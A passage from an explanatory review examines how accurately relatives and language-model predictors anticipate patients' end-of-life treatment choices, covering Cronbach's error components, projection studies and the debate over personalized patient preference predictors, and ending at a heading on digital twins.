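The time between the two answers also matters. In most accuracy studies, the patient and the relative answer at about the same time, so a change of mind a year later can't explain a wrong prediction. Only noise in a single answer can, such as when the patient misunderstood the question or found the options nearly equal. Estimating that noise would take a second interview soon after the first. Changes over a year or two matter more for a living will, which a hospital may read long after the patient signed it, and for a relative relying on an old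 conversation.

Dividing accuracy by stability doesn't put the relatives ahead of the majority answer, because it raises both scores. With a stability of 80%, the relatives' 74% on Smucker's questions becomes 92.5%, and the majority answer's 75% becomes 94%. So although unstable answers can explain why nobody scores 100%, they can't explain why relatives, who know the patient, do no better than a rule that ignores the patient.

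### Imagined and real illness

Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without serious illness. One explanation is that sick people have had reason to think about their treatment choices, whereas healthy people are guessing. The patients in the stroke study were 46 years old on average and had not had a stroke, and those in the study by Houts and colleagues were healthy. A relative who matches such answers has predicted only what a healthy person expects to want when ill. Critics of preference predictors already distrust such forecasts, and living wills written in good health have the same weakness.

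Relatives also face a different task when the scenarios are imagined. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the published figures are too high, because grief and stress may make it harder for relatives making real decisions to take in medical facts or reason clearly. Frey and colleagues observed that their families took the exercise seriously, and some discussed the scenarios for as long as an hour and a half, but nobody's treatment depended on the outcome. The figures could also be too low, because a relative making a real decision hears about one actual illness instead of two dozen imagined ones, can question the doctors, and may remember what the patient recently said about it. Studies of imagined scenarios cannot measure which effect is larger.

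Finally, relatives who correctly predict what a patient would choose may still decide differently. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans descriptions of hospitalized older patients and asked what care they would recommend. Respondents were more likely to disregard the patient's wishes about life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people agreed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A husband may know that his wife would refuse a ventilator and still ask the doctors to keep her alive. He would do well in the accuracy studies, which test only whether he can predict her choice.

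## How people's predictions of each other mix knowledge, stereotype and projection

A wife who correctly predicts that her husband would refuse a breathing machine may remember something he said about it. She may know only that most men his age would refuse one. Or she may be projecting, assuming he would refuse because she would. She gets the same exact-match score in all three cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to compare her predictions with more than her husband's answers.

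### Cronbach's four components

In the early 1950s, psychologists often measured "empathy" by asking one person to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, then adding up the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report he turned into an article in 1955, argued that nobody can interpret such a total because it mixes several skills. He showed that it splits exactly into four parts.

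In this invented example, three patients rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to accept each of three treatments. A nurse who has cared for many patients but has never met these three predicts the same three ratings for each patient.

| | Antibiotics | Feeding tube | Breathing machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
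| Average answer | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nurse's prediction for each patient | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Cronbach's total is the squared error, summed over the questions and averaged over the targets. The nurse's squared errors add up to 2 for Anna, 5 for Ben and 14 for Carla, so her total is 21 ÷ 3, or 7. In symbols, with p for predictions, a for answers, N targets (t) and k questions (i):

error = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (pₜᵢ − aₜᵢ)²

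This always equals the sum of four terms:

| Component | Formula | Nurse's error |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | k(p̄ − ā)² | 3 × (5 − 4)² = 3 |
| Differential elevation | (k/N) Σₜ [(p̄ₜ − p̄) − (āₜ − ā)]² | (3/3) × (1 + 0 + 1) = 2 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Σᵢ [(p̄ᵢ − p̄) − (āᵢ − ā)]² | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Differential accuracy | (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (p′ₜᵢ − a′ₜᵢ)² | (1/3) × 6 = 2 |

A bar means an average. For predictions, p̄ₜ is the average for one target, p̄ᵢ is the average for one question, and p̄ is the average of all predictions. The symbols p′ and a′ are what remains of a prediction and an answer after subtracting the target's and the question's averages and adding back the overall average. All four terms measure error, including the two Cronbach named "accuracy", so zero is a perfect score.

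Elevation is the error in the overall level. The nurse expects an average of 5 and the patients average 4, perhaps only because she uses a higher part of the scale. Lowering every prediction by one point would reduce her error from 7 to 4 without her learning anything about Anna, Ben or Carla.

Her stereotype accuracy is perfect because she knows that people are much more willing to take antibiotics than to go on a breathing machine. But she misses that Anna accepts more treatment than the others and Carla less, which is differential elevation. She also misses the pattern in each patient's answers. Given Anna's general willingness, one would expect her to rate the feeding tube 5 and the breathing machine 3, but Anna rates them 6 and 2. Predicting this takes knowledge of Anna in particular, which only the differential accuracy term measures.

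Suppose a friend of all three patients knows exactly how willing each one is overall, but knows nothing about the treatments. The friend predicts 5 for all of Anna's answers, 4 for Ben's and 3 for Carla's. The friend's total error is 10, of which 8 comes from the stereotype accuracy component. The nurse's total error is lower, even though she has never met the patients.

The correction described earlier, which subtracts the average for each question from the predictions and from the answers, removes elevation and stereotype accuracy but leaves differential elevation and differential accuracy mixed together. That may be acceptable for treatment choices, where it is useful to know how willing Anna is to be treated in general. On an opinion survey, differential elevation might only reflect a habit of circling high numbers.

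### Why a little knowledge can lower the score

Cronbach also worked out what a judge should do with weak information. For a single question, and with the average level right, the mean squared error across targets is:

s² + S² − 2rsS

Here s is the standard deviation of the judge's predictions, S is the standard deviation of the true answers, and r is the correlation between the predictions and the answers. The error is smallest when s = rS, so a judge should spread the predictions less than the answers vary, and much less when the correlation is low.

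One of his examples is a teacher who guesses pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose the guesses correlate 0.4 with the true scores. If the teacher spreads the guesses as widely as real IQs, the mean squared error is about 307. Guessing the average for every pupil gives 256, so the teacher does worse than someone who can't tell the pupils apart. Keeping the guesses in the same order but reducing their standard deviation to 6.4 gives 215, the lowest error possible at that correlation.

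This may be part of why relatives' predictions are no more accurate than the majority answer. A daughter might know something real about her father and depart from the common answer too often because of it. Cronbach cites similar, earlier evidence from the psychologist Nathaniel Gage. Gage's judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

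Cronbach tested his method on eight candidates for an interviewing job, who had interviewed each other and then predicted each partner's answers to questions about the interview. They were fairly good at judging which questions would get higher ratings (the correlations averaged about 0.7) and much worse at judging which people would give them. The same candidates tended to have high differential accuracy from question to question, with a reliability of 0.73. The stable part of this accuracy was how widely they spread their predictions, which had a reliability of 0.79, while their success at putting people in the right order had a reliability of only 0.18. Eight people are far too few to generalize from, as Cronbach says, but the example shows how a judge can get consistently good scores just by predicting small differences between people.

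### Relatives who predict their own wishes

To detect projection, researchers also need to know what the predictor would choose in the target's situation. In two studies, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001, *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*) compared relatives' predictions with the patients' wishes and with the relatives' own wishes. The relatives' own wishes accounted for more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' wishes did.

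Accuracy alone could not have shown this, because most relatives and patients want many of the same things. Suppose a daughter and her father would give the same answer to 80 out of 100 treatment questions. She would predict 80 of his answers correctly by copying her own, but only 75 if she tried to remember what he has said and was right three times out of four.

| Daughter's method | 80 questions where they agree | 20 questions where they differ | Total |
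|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her own answer | 80 right | 0 right | 80% |
| Recalls his remarks | 60 right | 15 right | 75% |

The daughter who copies her own answers scores higher overall despite knowing nothing about her father. A correct prediction on the 80 questions where they agree is weak evidence that she knows him, since copying gives the same result. The 20 questions where they differ are more informative because copying always fails on them.

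Marks and Arkes (2008) used data on seriously ill patients to check whether relatives' wrong predictions matched what the relatives themselves wanted for the patient. In one comparison 62.5% of the wrong predictions did, and in another 88.4%. When there are only two possible answers, about half would match if predictions and wishes were unrelated and evenly split, so the lower figure is fairly modest evidence of projection. These figures also don't measure quite the same thing as the comparison by Fagerlin's group, because what a son wants for his mother may differ from what he would want for himself.

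Spouses in a healthier sample also projected their own preferences onto each other. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, analysed 2,750 married couples in their mid-60s. Spouses were wrong about each other's preferences 13% of the time in a scenario with cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one with physical pain.

Ratings of many statements allow a finer measurement than a few yes-or-no questions. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, recruited 90 pairs of relatives through a hospital in Saudi Arabia (30 married couples, 30 parent-child pairs and 30 sibling pairs). Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life, such as "I don't want to die alone", by how much they mattered, first for themselves and then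 as they thought their relative would. The predicted ranking was closer to the predictor's own ranking (average correlation 0.68) than to the relative's (0.42). Controlling for the predictor's own ranking reduced the 0.42 to 0.26.

Given these averages, two relatives' own rankings must have correlated at roughly 0.36. A participant who reused their own ranking as the prediction would have done nearly as well as those who tried to predict their relative's ranking.

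Not every mistake came from projection, though. When Hammami and colleagues grouped similar rankings statistically, 24% of the predictions were grouped with only the predictor's own ranking, 9% with only the relative's, 32% with both, and 34% with neither. Spouses were the most confident that they could decide for each other, but siblings' predictions matched their relatives' rankings best.

### When copying one's own answer is sensible

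Psychologists had a low opinion of projection, partly because *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) found in four studies that people overestimate how common their own responses are. The standard view was that people predict others less accurately because they rely too much on themselves. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) disputed this.

His argument starts from the fact that your own answer is evidence about other people's. If 80% of people choose the same option, two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time, so predicting your own answer beats a coin flip even for a stranger. Predicting the majority answer would do better still, but you may not know what it is. Your own answer is usually better evidence about a spouse or friend, because people tend to choose partners and friends who resemble them. Your other evidence might be only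 a vague impression or a half-remembered remark. Whether someone projects too much therefore depends on how similar the other person is to them and how good their other information is.

Hoch built a model of how much weight people ought to give their own position, and tested it by having graduate students predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow student or their own spouse. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. This was often true even of people who overestimated how much others agreed with them, because they had trouble finding other useful information and using it consistently.

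So a researcher who finds that people overestimate agreement can't assume that they predict badly. Still, Hoch's defence applies to average accuracy. The copying daughter scores 80%, but she is wrong on all 20 questions where her father disagrees with her. Substituted judgment matters most on those questions, because on the others he would get the same treatment if she simply followed her own wishes. The right weight is also hard to work out in practice, because it depends on how similar the two people are on this kind of question, and couples are not good at judging that.

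### Couples guessing each other's tastes

Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) had already described spouses' predictions as anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from one answer and move away from it. In their study, spouses' predictions about new product ideas correlated 0.27 with their partners' actual preferences. Hoch's participants predicted their spouses' attitudes with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.08 when they predicted the average consumer's.

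In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) collected enough data to compare couples with several simpler predictors. They asked 38 younger couples (24 years old on average) and 20 older ones (69 on average) to rate 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale, and then to predict their partner's ratings. Most items were unfamiliar, so participants could rarely rely on remembering that their partner had liked a particular film. Six to eight weeks later, most participants rated everything again.

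| Predictor | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Copying one's own rating | 34.5% |
| Most common rating | 39.9% |
| Partner's prediction | 40.2% |
| Target's own earlier rating | 53.1% |

The partners beat pure projection by almost six points, so they must have also used something else. But they were only about as accurate as someone who always guessed the most common rating. They thought they had got 61.7% right, which is more than the targets got when they repeated their own ratings.

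Predictions were right 57.4% of the time when the partners had given the same rating and 31.2% when they hadn't. Scheibehenne and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity helps prediction. Similarity does raise the score, but the higher score is little evidence of insight, because when two partners agree, a correct prediction always matches the predictor's own rating.

The older couples, who had been together for about 41 years on average, predicted their partners' ratings correctly 36.5% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the younger couples. Always guessing the most common rating in their own age group would have been right 44.1% of the time. The older participants predicted well when they and their partner agreed. When they disagreed, they still predicted their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the younger participants. This looks like Hoch's overprojection,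 in a group where he would least expect it. The researchers compared different couples at one point in time, so they can't tell whether four decades of marriage caused the difference. Age, hearing and memory, or habits specific to that generation could also explain it.

### Predicting and deciding are different tasks

Batteux and colleagues measured how far people's decisions for someone else depart from their predictions of what that person would choose. They asked 153 British adults to imagine an illness that would kill them without treatment, and to say whether they would accept a treatment as its chance of success fell from 90% to 10%. If the treatment failed, they would survive but be bedbound or unaware. Participants answered for themselves, predicted their partner's answers, and decided on their partner's behalf, in random order.

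On average, participants' predictions of their partner's choices differed from their own choices by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they decided for their partner, they chose more treatment than they believed their partner wanted, accepting it at a chance of success 4.8 points lower than they thought their partner would and 6.7 points lower than they would for themselves. Having discussed the subject beforehand made no detectable difference to how closely people followed their own predictions.

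The similarity between participants' predictions and their own choices is weaker evidence of projection than it may seem. Batteux and colleagues compared averages and did not ask the partners anything. In a sample of people in couples, the partners are probably much like the participants on average, so perfectly accurate predictions could have produced the same result. This problem doesn't affect the difference between what participants predicted their partners would choose and what they decided for them, because the same person gave both answers about the same partner.

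The gap matters for any study that scores decisions as if they were predictions. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier study of older couples in which participants accepted life-sustaining treatment for their partner more often than the partner accepted it for themselves. A researcher who counts those mismatches as errors can't distinguish a wife who knows her husband's wishes but can't bring herself to follow them from one who doesn't know them.

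### Separating the three sources

With enough data, a regression can estimate how much of a prediction comes from each source. Each row of data is one target and one question:

prediction = b₀ + b₁ × target's answer + b₂ × predictor's own answer + b₃ × group average + error

The group average is the average answer to that question among people other than the target and the predictor. If b₁ is above zero, the predictions follow the target's answers even after allowing for what the predictor wants and what people in general want. b₂ measures projection, and b₃ measures reliance on the stereotype. Someone who only copies their own answers has b₂ = 1, with b₁ and b₃ both zero. The nurse has b₃ = 1, and the extra point she adds to every prediction goes into b₀.

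Leaving the group average out of the regression can give very misleading results. Suppose half of the variation in answers comes from the questions, because some treatments are more popular than others, and the other half comes from individual differences that are uncorrelated between judge and target. A judge who predicts the average for everyone neither knows the target nor projects. But the target's answer and the judge's own answer both contain the average, so a regression on those two answers gives each a coefficient of 1/3, and the judge appears both to know something about the target and to project. Adding the group average to the regression reduces both coefficients to zero and makes b₃, the coefficient on the group average, equal to 1.

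Hammami and colleagues controlled for the predictor's own ranking but not for the average ranking, so some of the remaining correlation of 0.26 may come from knowledge of what most people want at the end of life. They also calculated that 38% of the predictive accuracy came from shared background, because the correlation fell by 38%, from 0.42 to 0.26, when they added the control. That share could be too low because they didn't control for the group average.

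The choice of group also affects b₁. If the average covers all adults, a wife who only knows that men in their seventies tend to refuse breathing machines will seem to know something about her husband in particular. Using the average for men of his age counts that knowledge in b₃ instead. Noise in the target's answers lowers b₁. Since participants in the taste study repeated only 53.1% of their ratings, a low b₁ on data like theirs would not prove that partners are ignorant of each other.

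The regression needs pairs of people who disagree with each other. If a husband and wife answer almost every question the same way, b₁ and b₂ multiply nearly identical numbers, and the estimates become too uncertain to use. Recruiting more such couples helps very little, so researchers have to include questions on which partners often differ.

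## Language models predicting patients' treatment choices

Between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults can't decide for themselves when doctors need a decision, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. If relatives predict these patients' wishes no better than the majority answer does, a hospital could at least show relatives the majority answer, or a refined version of it. Funer and Hempeler trace this idea to the rule based on opinion polls that Shalowitz and colleagues published in 2007. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor.

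### From population surveys to one person's writings

Rid and Wendler proposed a large survey that would ask people which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses and record characteristics such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. For an unconscious patient, the hospital would enter the patient's characteristics and get back the probability that the patient would want the treatment. Doctors and relatives could use the result as a starting point for discussion, as a default that relatives may reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

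Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, cite Smucker, Houts and Shalowitz as evidence that such a predictor might be more accurate than most relatives at predicting a patient's choices. But those studies support predicting from a general rule or the majority answer, and they are weak evidence that adding demographics improves on either.

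Many critics had a different objection, which would apply even to a very accurate predictor. They argued that decisions for a patient should rest on that patient's own values, and that what other people of the same age and sex want is the wrong kind of reason. Earp and colleagues discuss a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own emails might suggest that she would have wanted it.

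Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material from one person. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller collection of text, so that its output shifts towards the patterns in that text. The collection could include the person's emails, blog posts, health records, purchase histories, or answers to questions about imagined treatments. The model would predict which treatment the patient wants, how the patient would like others to make the decision, and how strong these preferences are.

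A model that has only someone's emails must infer their choice about a feeding tube from remarks about work, family and politics. This is a very different problem from using a person's questionnaire answers to ten treatment dilemmas to predict their answer to an eleventh. The experiments described below are all closer to the second problem. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the original proposal.

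In 2024 they thought that a predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives, whose accuracy they described as around chance. Prince and colleagues likewise call relatives no more reliable than chance. Somewhat better than chance is too low a standard, because relatives were right 68% of the time in the pooled studies, and the majority answer did about as well. If a personalized predictor can't beat the majority answer, a hospital could do as well without reading the patient's email.

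### A predictor built from survey answers

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version of the survey-based predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographics, another on the kind of information found in health records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They used fivefold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four.

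The best of the three models predicted participants' answers with 70.6% accuracy, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. Earp and colleagues (2026) consider this encouraging for personalized prediction, and expect a model fine-tuned on data about the individual to be even more accurate. They also note that two earlier critics of their proposal helped to build the model.

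The result gives that expectation little support. The demographic model also beat the partners, so a model can beat them without personal information. If about 70% of participants gave the same answer, 70.6% would be no better than the majority baseline. Comparing the accuracy of the demographic and personalized models is more informative than the comparison with partners, since both models predict the same people's answers to the same question.

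### Predictors trained on dilemmas

A personalized predictor could also learn from imagined medical dilemmas instead of emails. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine in Singapore, describes one in development. The predictor is meant to learn from a series of scenarios how a person's priorities shift, for instance between living longer and not burdening others, and then suggest treatment choices in new scenarios.

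A test of such a predictor needs to compare its accuracy with that of patients' relatives, both with and without access to the model's output. Suppose ten patients each train a model on their choices in some dilemmas, then make choices in ten new ones. The models correctly predict 80 of the 100 new choices, the patients' relatives predict 60, and relatives who have seen the models' output predict 65.

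These 100 predictions are weaker evidence than one prediction for each of 100 people would be, because a single patient with unusually predictable views can add ten correct predictions to the score. The model would also have to beat the majority baseline, and the example doesn't show whether it does.

The similarity between the test and training dilemmas also matters. For example, a training dilemma might involve a breathing machine after a severe stroke, and a test dilemma might involve one after a severe head injury. If the patient refused the machine in the first, predicting a refusal in the second will usually be right, and that doesn't require a language model. A fair test would compare the model with a simple rule that copies the patient's answer to the most similar training dilemma.

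Seeing the model's predictions raised the relatives' correct answers only from 60 to 65, although they would have been right 80 times if they had adopted those predictions. Real relatives might distrust the model, or be unable to bring themselves to predict a refusal. A model that advises relatives can therefore be much more accurate than the decisions they make with its help.

### GPT-4 and synthetic patients

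A discrete choice experiment asks people to make a series of choices between two options that differ in several attributes. For example, one cancer treatment might offer longer expected survival, while the other might cost less and leave the patient with fewer limitations. From these choices, researchers can estimate how much each attribute matters to people. In 2024, Earp and colleagues listed such experiments as possible training material.

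Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used this format to test GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20. Its accuracy was 70.5% when the 28 questions were the same for everyone and 69.9% when the researchers picked them at random. It was more accurate on questions where the two treatments differed more noticeably.

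In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same group then looked at patients who differ from one another. They generated 605 synthetic patients from a study of people choosing between donor kidneys. Each kidney came with a waiting time, a period of normal function and a period of low function. Every patient made six choices, and GPT-4 predicted one of them from some of the others.

| Choices GPT-4 saw | Cancer treatments | Donor kidneys |
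|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75.5% |
| 3 | – | 78.2% |
| 5 | 53% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 64% | – |
| 28 | about 70% | – |

With five earlier choices, GPT-4 was barely better than a coin flip in one study and right four times out of five in the other. Its skill at learning about a patient can hardly explain this gap. The kidney questions were probably easier, because nearly everyone prefers a kidney that works longer and arrives sooner, and when one option is better on most attributes, a predictor needs no information about the patient. The table supports this explanation, since GPT-4 was already at 75.5% after one earlier choice, and four more choices added 4.5 points, or about 27 correct predictions out of 605. The no-information baseline would be needed to show how much even the first choice contributed.

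A bigger limitation is that no actual patient made the choices GPT-4 predicted. For the kidney study, Cheng and colleagues drew them from a mixed logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. The model gives each option a value V by multiplying each attribute by a weight and adding up the results. Each synthetic patient gets their own weights, drawn at random from a distribution that researchers estimated from real patients. The probability that the patient chooses kidney A over kidney B is then:

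P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A is worth one unit more than B to this patient, the formula gives a 0.73 probability that the patient picks A. The computer then makes a random choice between A and B using that probability. If A is worth two units more, the probability of picking A is 0.88.

A predictor that knew a patient's weights exactly would still be wrong on 27% of questions of the first kind, because the choices are partly random. Researchers can therefore calculate the highest possible accuracy in synthetic data, which they can never do with real people. They can also calculate the accuracy of a predictor that knew only the population's average weights. If that baseline were 79% and the maximum were 81%, GPT-4's 80% would mean that it had learned about half of what there was to learn about individuals. With a baseline of 80% and a maximum of 95%, the same score would mean that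 it had learned nothing about them.

Synthetic patients can't show whether the method works on people, because everything about them comes from the formula. A real patient might refuse any treatment that means moving away from her grandchildren, or stop reading the cost column after the tenth question. A mixed logit model turns habits like these into weights and random noise, and the synthetic patients are built only from those. GPT-4's score therefore measures how well it recovers the behaviour of the statistical model. This is still a sensible first check, since a method that fails on such tidy data is unlikely to succeed on real choices.

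Another problem with the cancer study is that its 50 synthetic patients may all have wanted roughly the same things, in which case GPT-4 could have reached 70% by learning what the typical patient wants. Cheng and colleagues describe this earlier work as a prediction of average choices from homogeneous preference data. A poster on the same experiment, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, reports that accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 7.8 points for fixed questions and 10.9 for random ones. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, since with 20 questions per patient and a 70% chance of being right on each, the standard deviation would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or 10.2 points.

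The poster also describes GPT-4 as more accurate than caregivers, whose accuracy it puts at 50%. The full article by Cheng and colleagues claims only that GPT-4 is about as accurate as human proxies. That claim fits the earlier research better, but the comparison is still inexact because the proxies were predicting real people's answers to different questions.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models make good use of a few examples of a real person's choices. Its respondents made moral choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, not choices about their own treatment. Showing the language models 20 of a respondent's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that respondent's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82.4% right where respondents had to choose and 76.1% where they could remain undecided,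 so the examples contained useful information about the individual that the language models failed to use. A study that finds GPT-4 is right 70% or 80% of the time should also test a simple statistical model trained on the same choices, since that model might do better and takes very little computation.

### A prototype that people trained for themselves

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called ACPAgent for advance care planning, in which people decide on future medical care while they still can. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 took part, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

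Participants first told the system which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios that followed a person with cancer from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they said whether they would want resuscitation and why. After answering, they saw the system's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. Their choice and comments went into the prompt for the next scenario, so the "training" did not change the model itself.

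Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine cites this agreement as an early result for its predictor. But participants stated their agreement after reading the system's arguments. In nine cases the system had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person agreed with it anyway. As a test of prediction, the choice made beforehand is the right answer key, and the results that Sim and colleagues list for each participant allow a recount:

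| Predictor | All five scenarios (75 choices) | Last four scenarios (60 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| ACPAgent | 56 | 44 |
| Most common choice in each scenario | 53 | 41 |
| Participant's choice in the previous scenario | – | 43 |

The system matched 75% of the choices. Predicting the most common choice would have matched 71%, or about 65% if each participant's own choice is excluded when working out which is most common. On the last four scenarios, the system matched one more choice than a rule that repeats the participant's previous answer. With 15 participants, none of these differences means much. Sim and colleagues designed the study to learn what role people would want such a system to play, not to measure accuracy, and the 86.7% figure shouldn't be quoted as accuracy.

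Training the system also seems to have affected the participants. Nine of the 15 revised at least one stated preference while doing so, mostly goals of care or the limits on pain and cost. One woman lowered both limits from 5 to 1 after the scenario about a nursing home, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. Not every revision was a change of mind, since some participants changed a setting to steer the system. Still, one participant said it felt as if the system was training her to plan properly, and another said it gave her words for what she was feeling.

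Helping people form preferences may be the most useful thing the prototype does for someone planning their own care. But it makes prediction harder to study, because the model partly shapes any preference that forms during the conversation. Participants had also told the system their values, so part of its task was to act on them, a separate ability that *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines in clinical models. To measure prediction, a study would have to stop the training at some point and collect participants' choices in new scenarios without showing any recommendations.

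### Are such predictors unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor fails no matter what information the patient has left. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a chat that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain damaged and attached to a machine. A model fine-tuned on her messages will probably predict that she would refuse life support. But the predictor is unnecessary, because her family could read the message itself. They would also learn when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which is context that fine-tuning loses.

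Now suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model still produces an answer, perhaps in her style, but bases it on patterns learned from other people. Critics disliked the survey-based predictor for the same reason. In this case the personalized predictor is worse than the survey-based one, because nobody can see that its answer isn't really about Alice.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. In her example, Alice belonged for years to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often said so herself, but she recently told a friend she had doubts. Because the older view appears far more often in Alice's messages, Marchegiani expects the model to reproduce it. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find Alice's relevant statements, for and against, and show them word for word with dates and sources. She admits this would expose more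 of Alice's private life than a prediction would and might leave Alice's family without a clear answer.

The argument is weak where it claims that relevant evidence either settles the matter or is absent, because some evidence bears on a choice only in combination. In a discrete choice experiment, no single answer shows what the patient would choose in the next question, but 28 answers together show a lot about how she weighs survival against cost. A search tool could give those 28 answers to a relative, but he would have to weigh them in his head. A predictor could help here, and because the choices are the patient's own, it seems to meet Marchegiani's demand for individual evidence. However, nobody has shown that emails and chats contain much evidence of this kind.

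The 2026 defence by Earp and colleagues appeared a month before Marchegiani's article and answers earlier critics, some of whom had made similar points. They reply that whether a fine-tuned model falls back on what people in general say depends on technical choices, such as how many of its layers are retrained and for how long. They also suggest that a predictor could give reasons for its predictions. For instance, it could cite an email in which the patient wrote about someone else's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and added that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Marchegiani's point about lost sources applies here, because a fine-tuned model might invent the email. But relatives could use her tool to search for it, so the tool would be a useful check on the predictor as well as an alternative to it.

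Both sides also argue over the interview study by Park and colleagues, in which language models scored roughly 85%. Earp and colleagues take this result as a sign that models can infer personal preferences. Marchegiani replies that those models had the interview transcript in their prompt, that years of messages wouldn't fit in a prompt, and that fine-tuning on the messages would probably work less well. This is an argument against fine-tuning, not against prediction, because a search tool could pick out the relevant messages and put only those in the prompt. Both sides read too much into the 85%, because always guessing the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale.

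Earp and colleagues say that experiments will have to settle the technical questions, and several of Marchegiani's claims are indeed open to experiment. Researchers could recruit healthy people who are willing to share their messages, ask them about imagined treatments, and run these tests:

| Marchegiani's claim | Test | Result that would support her |
|---|---|---|
| Without relevant statements, the model gives a generic answer | Remove those statements, then compare with a model fine-tuned on someone else's messages | Both models are equally accurate |
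| With relevant statements, the prediction adds nothing | Show some relatives the statements and others the prediction | Relatives who see the statements predict at least as well |
| The model favours frequent views over recent ones | Choose people whose views have changed | The model predicts the old view |
| Readers can't tell a guess from a grounded prediction | Remove the relevant statements and show relatives the new output | Relatives trust it just as much |

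The second test is the one most relevant to hospitals, because relatives who distrust a prediction might still believe the patient's own words.

Earp and colleagues accept that no experiment can fully validate a predictor for patients who can't answer. Besides using imagined scenarios, they suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover, though the illness may have changed them by then. They also argue that a predictor no better than relatives could still be worthwhile, because it might ease the burden on families or help patients who have no relatives. For those patients, though, the predictor would again have to do better than the majority answer.

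Funer and Hempeler argue that a written directive is more than good evidence of what a patient wants, because writing it is itself a decision, whereas a prediction is not one even if it is always right. No benchmark can refute this argument, because it does not depend on how accurate predictions are. They conclude that developers should put as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting the wishes of those who haven't. A trial could help assess that recommendation by having one group spend an hour training a predictor and another spend an hour writing directives. Researchers could then compare how well the predictor and the directives anticipate people's choices in scenarios neither group had considered.

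The two approaches can also be combined. Earp and colleagues relay a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well enough to correct it. Each correction would show where the model was wrong about that person, and the signed document would be the person's own decision.

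## Digital twins of survey respondents answering new questions

Survey researchers can test predictions about individuals on a much larger scale than medical researchers can, because they have thousands of respondents who each answer hundreds of questions and can be invited back to answer new ones. Companies already sell digital twins as substitutes for customers in market research, and Peng and colleagues mention that twins might also be used in assistants that negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf.

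### Two encouraging results

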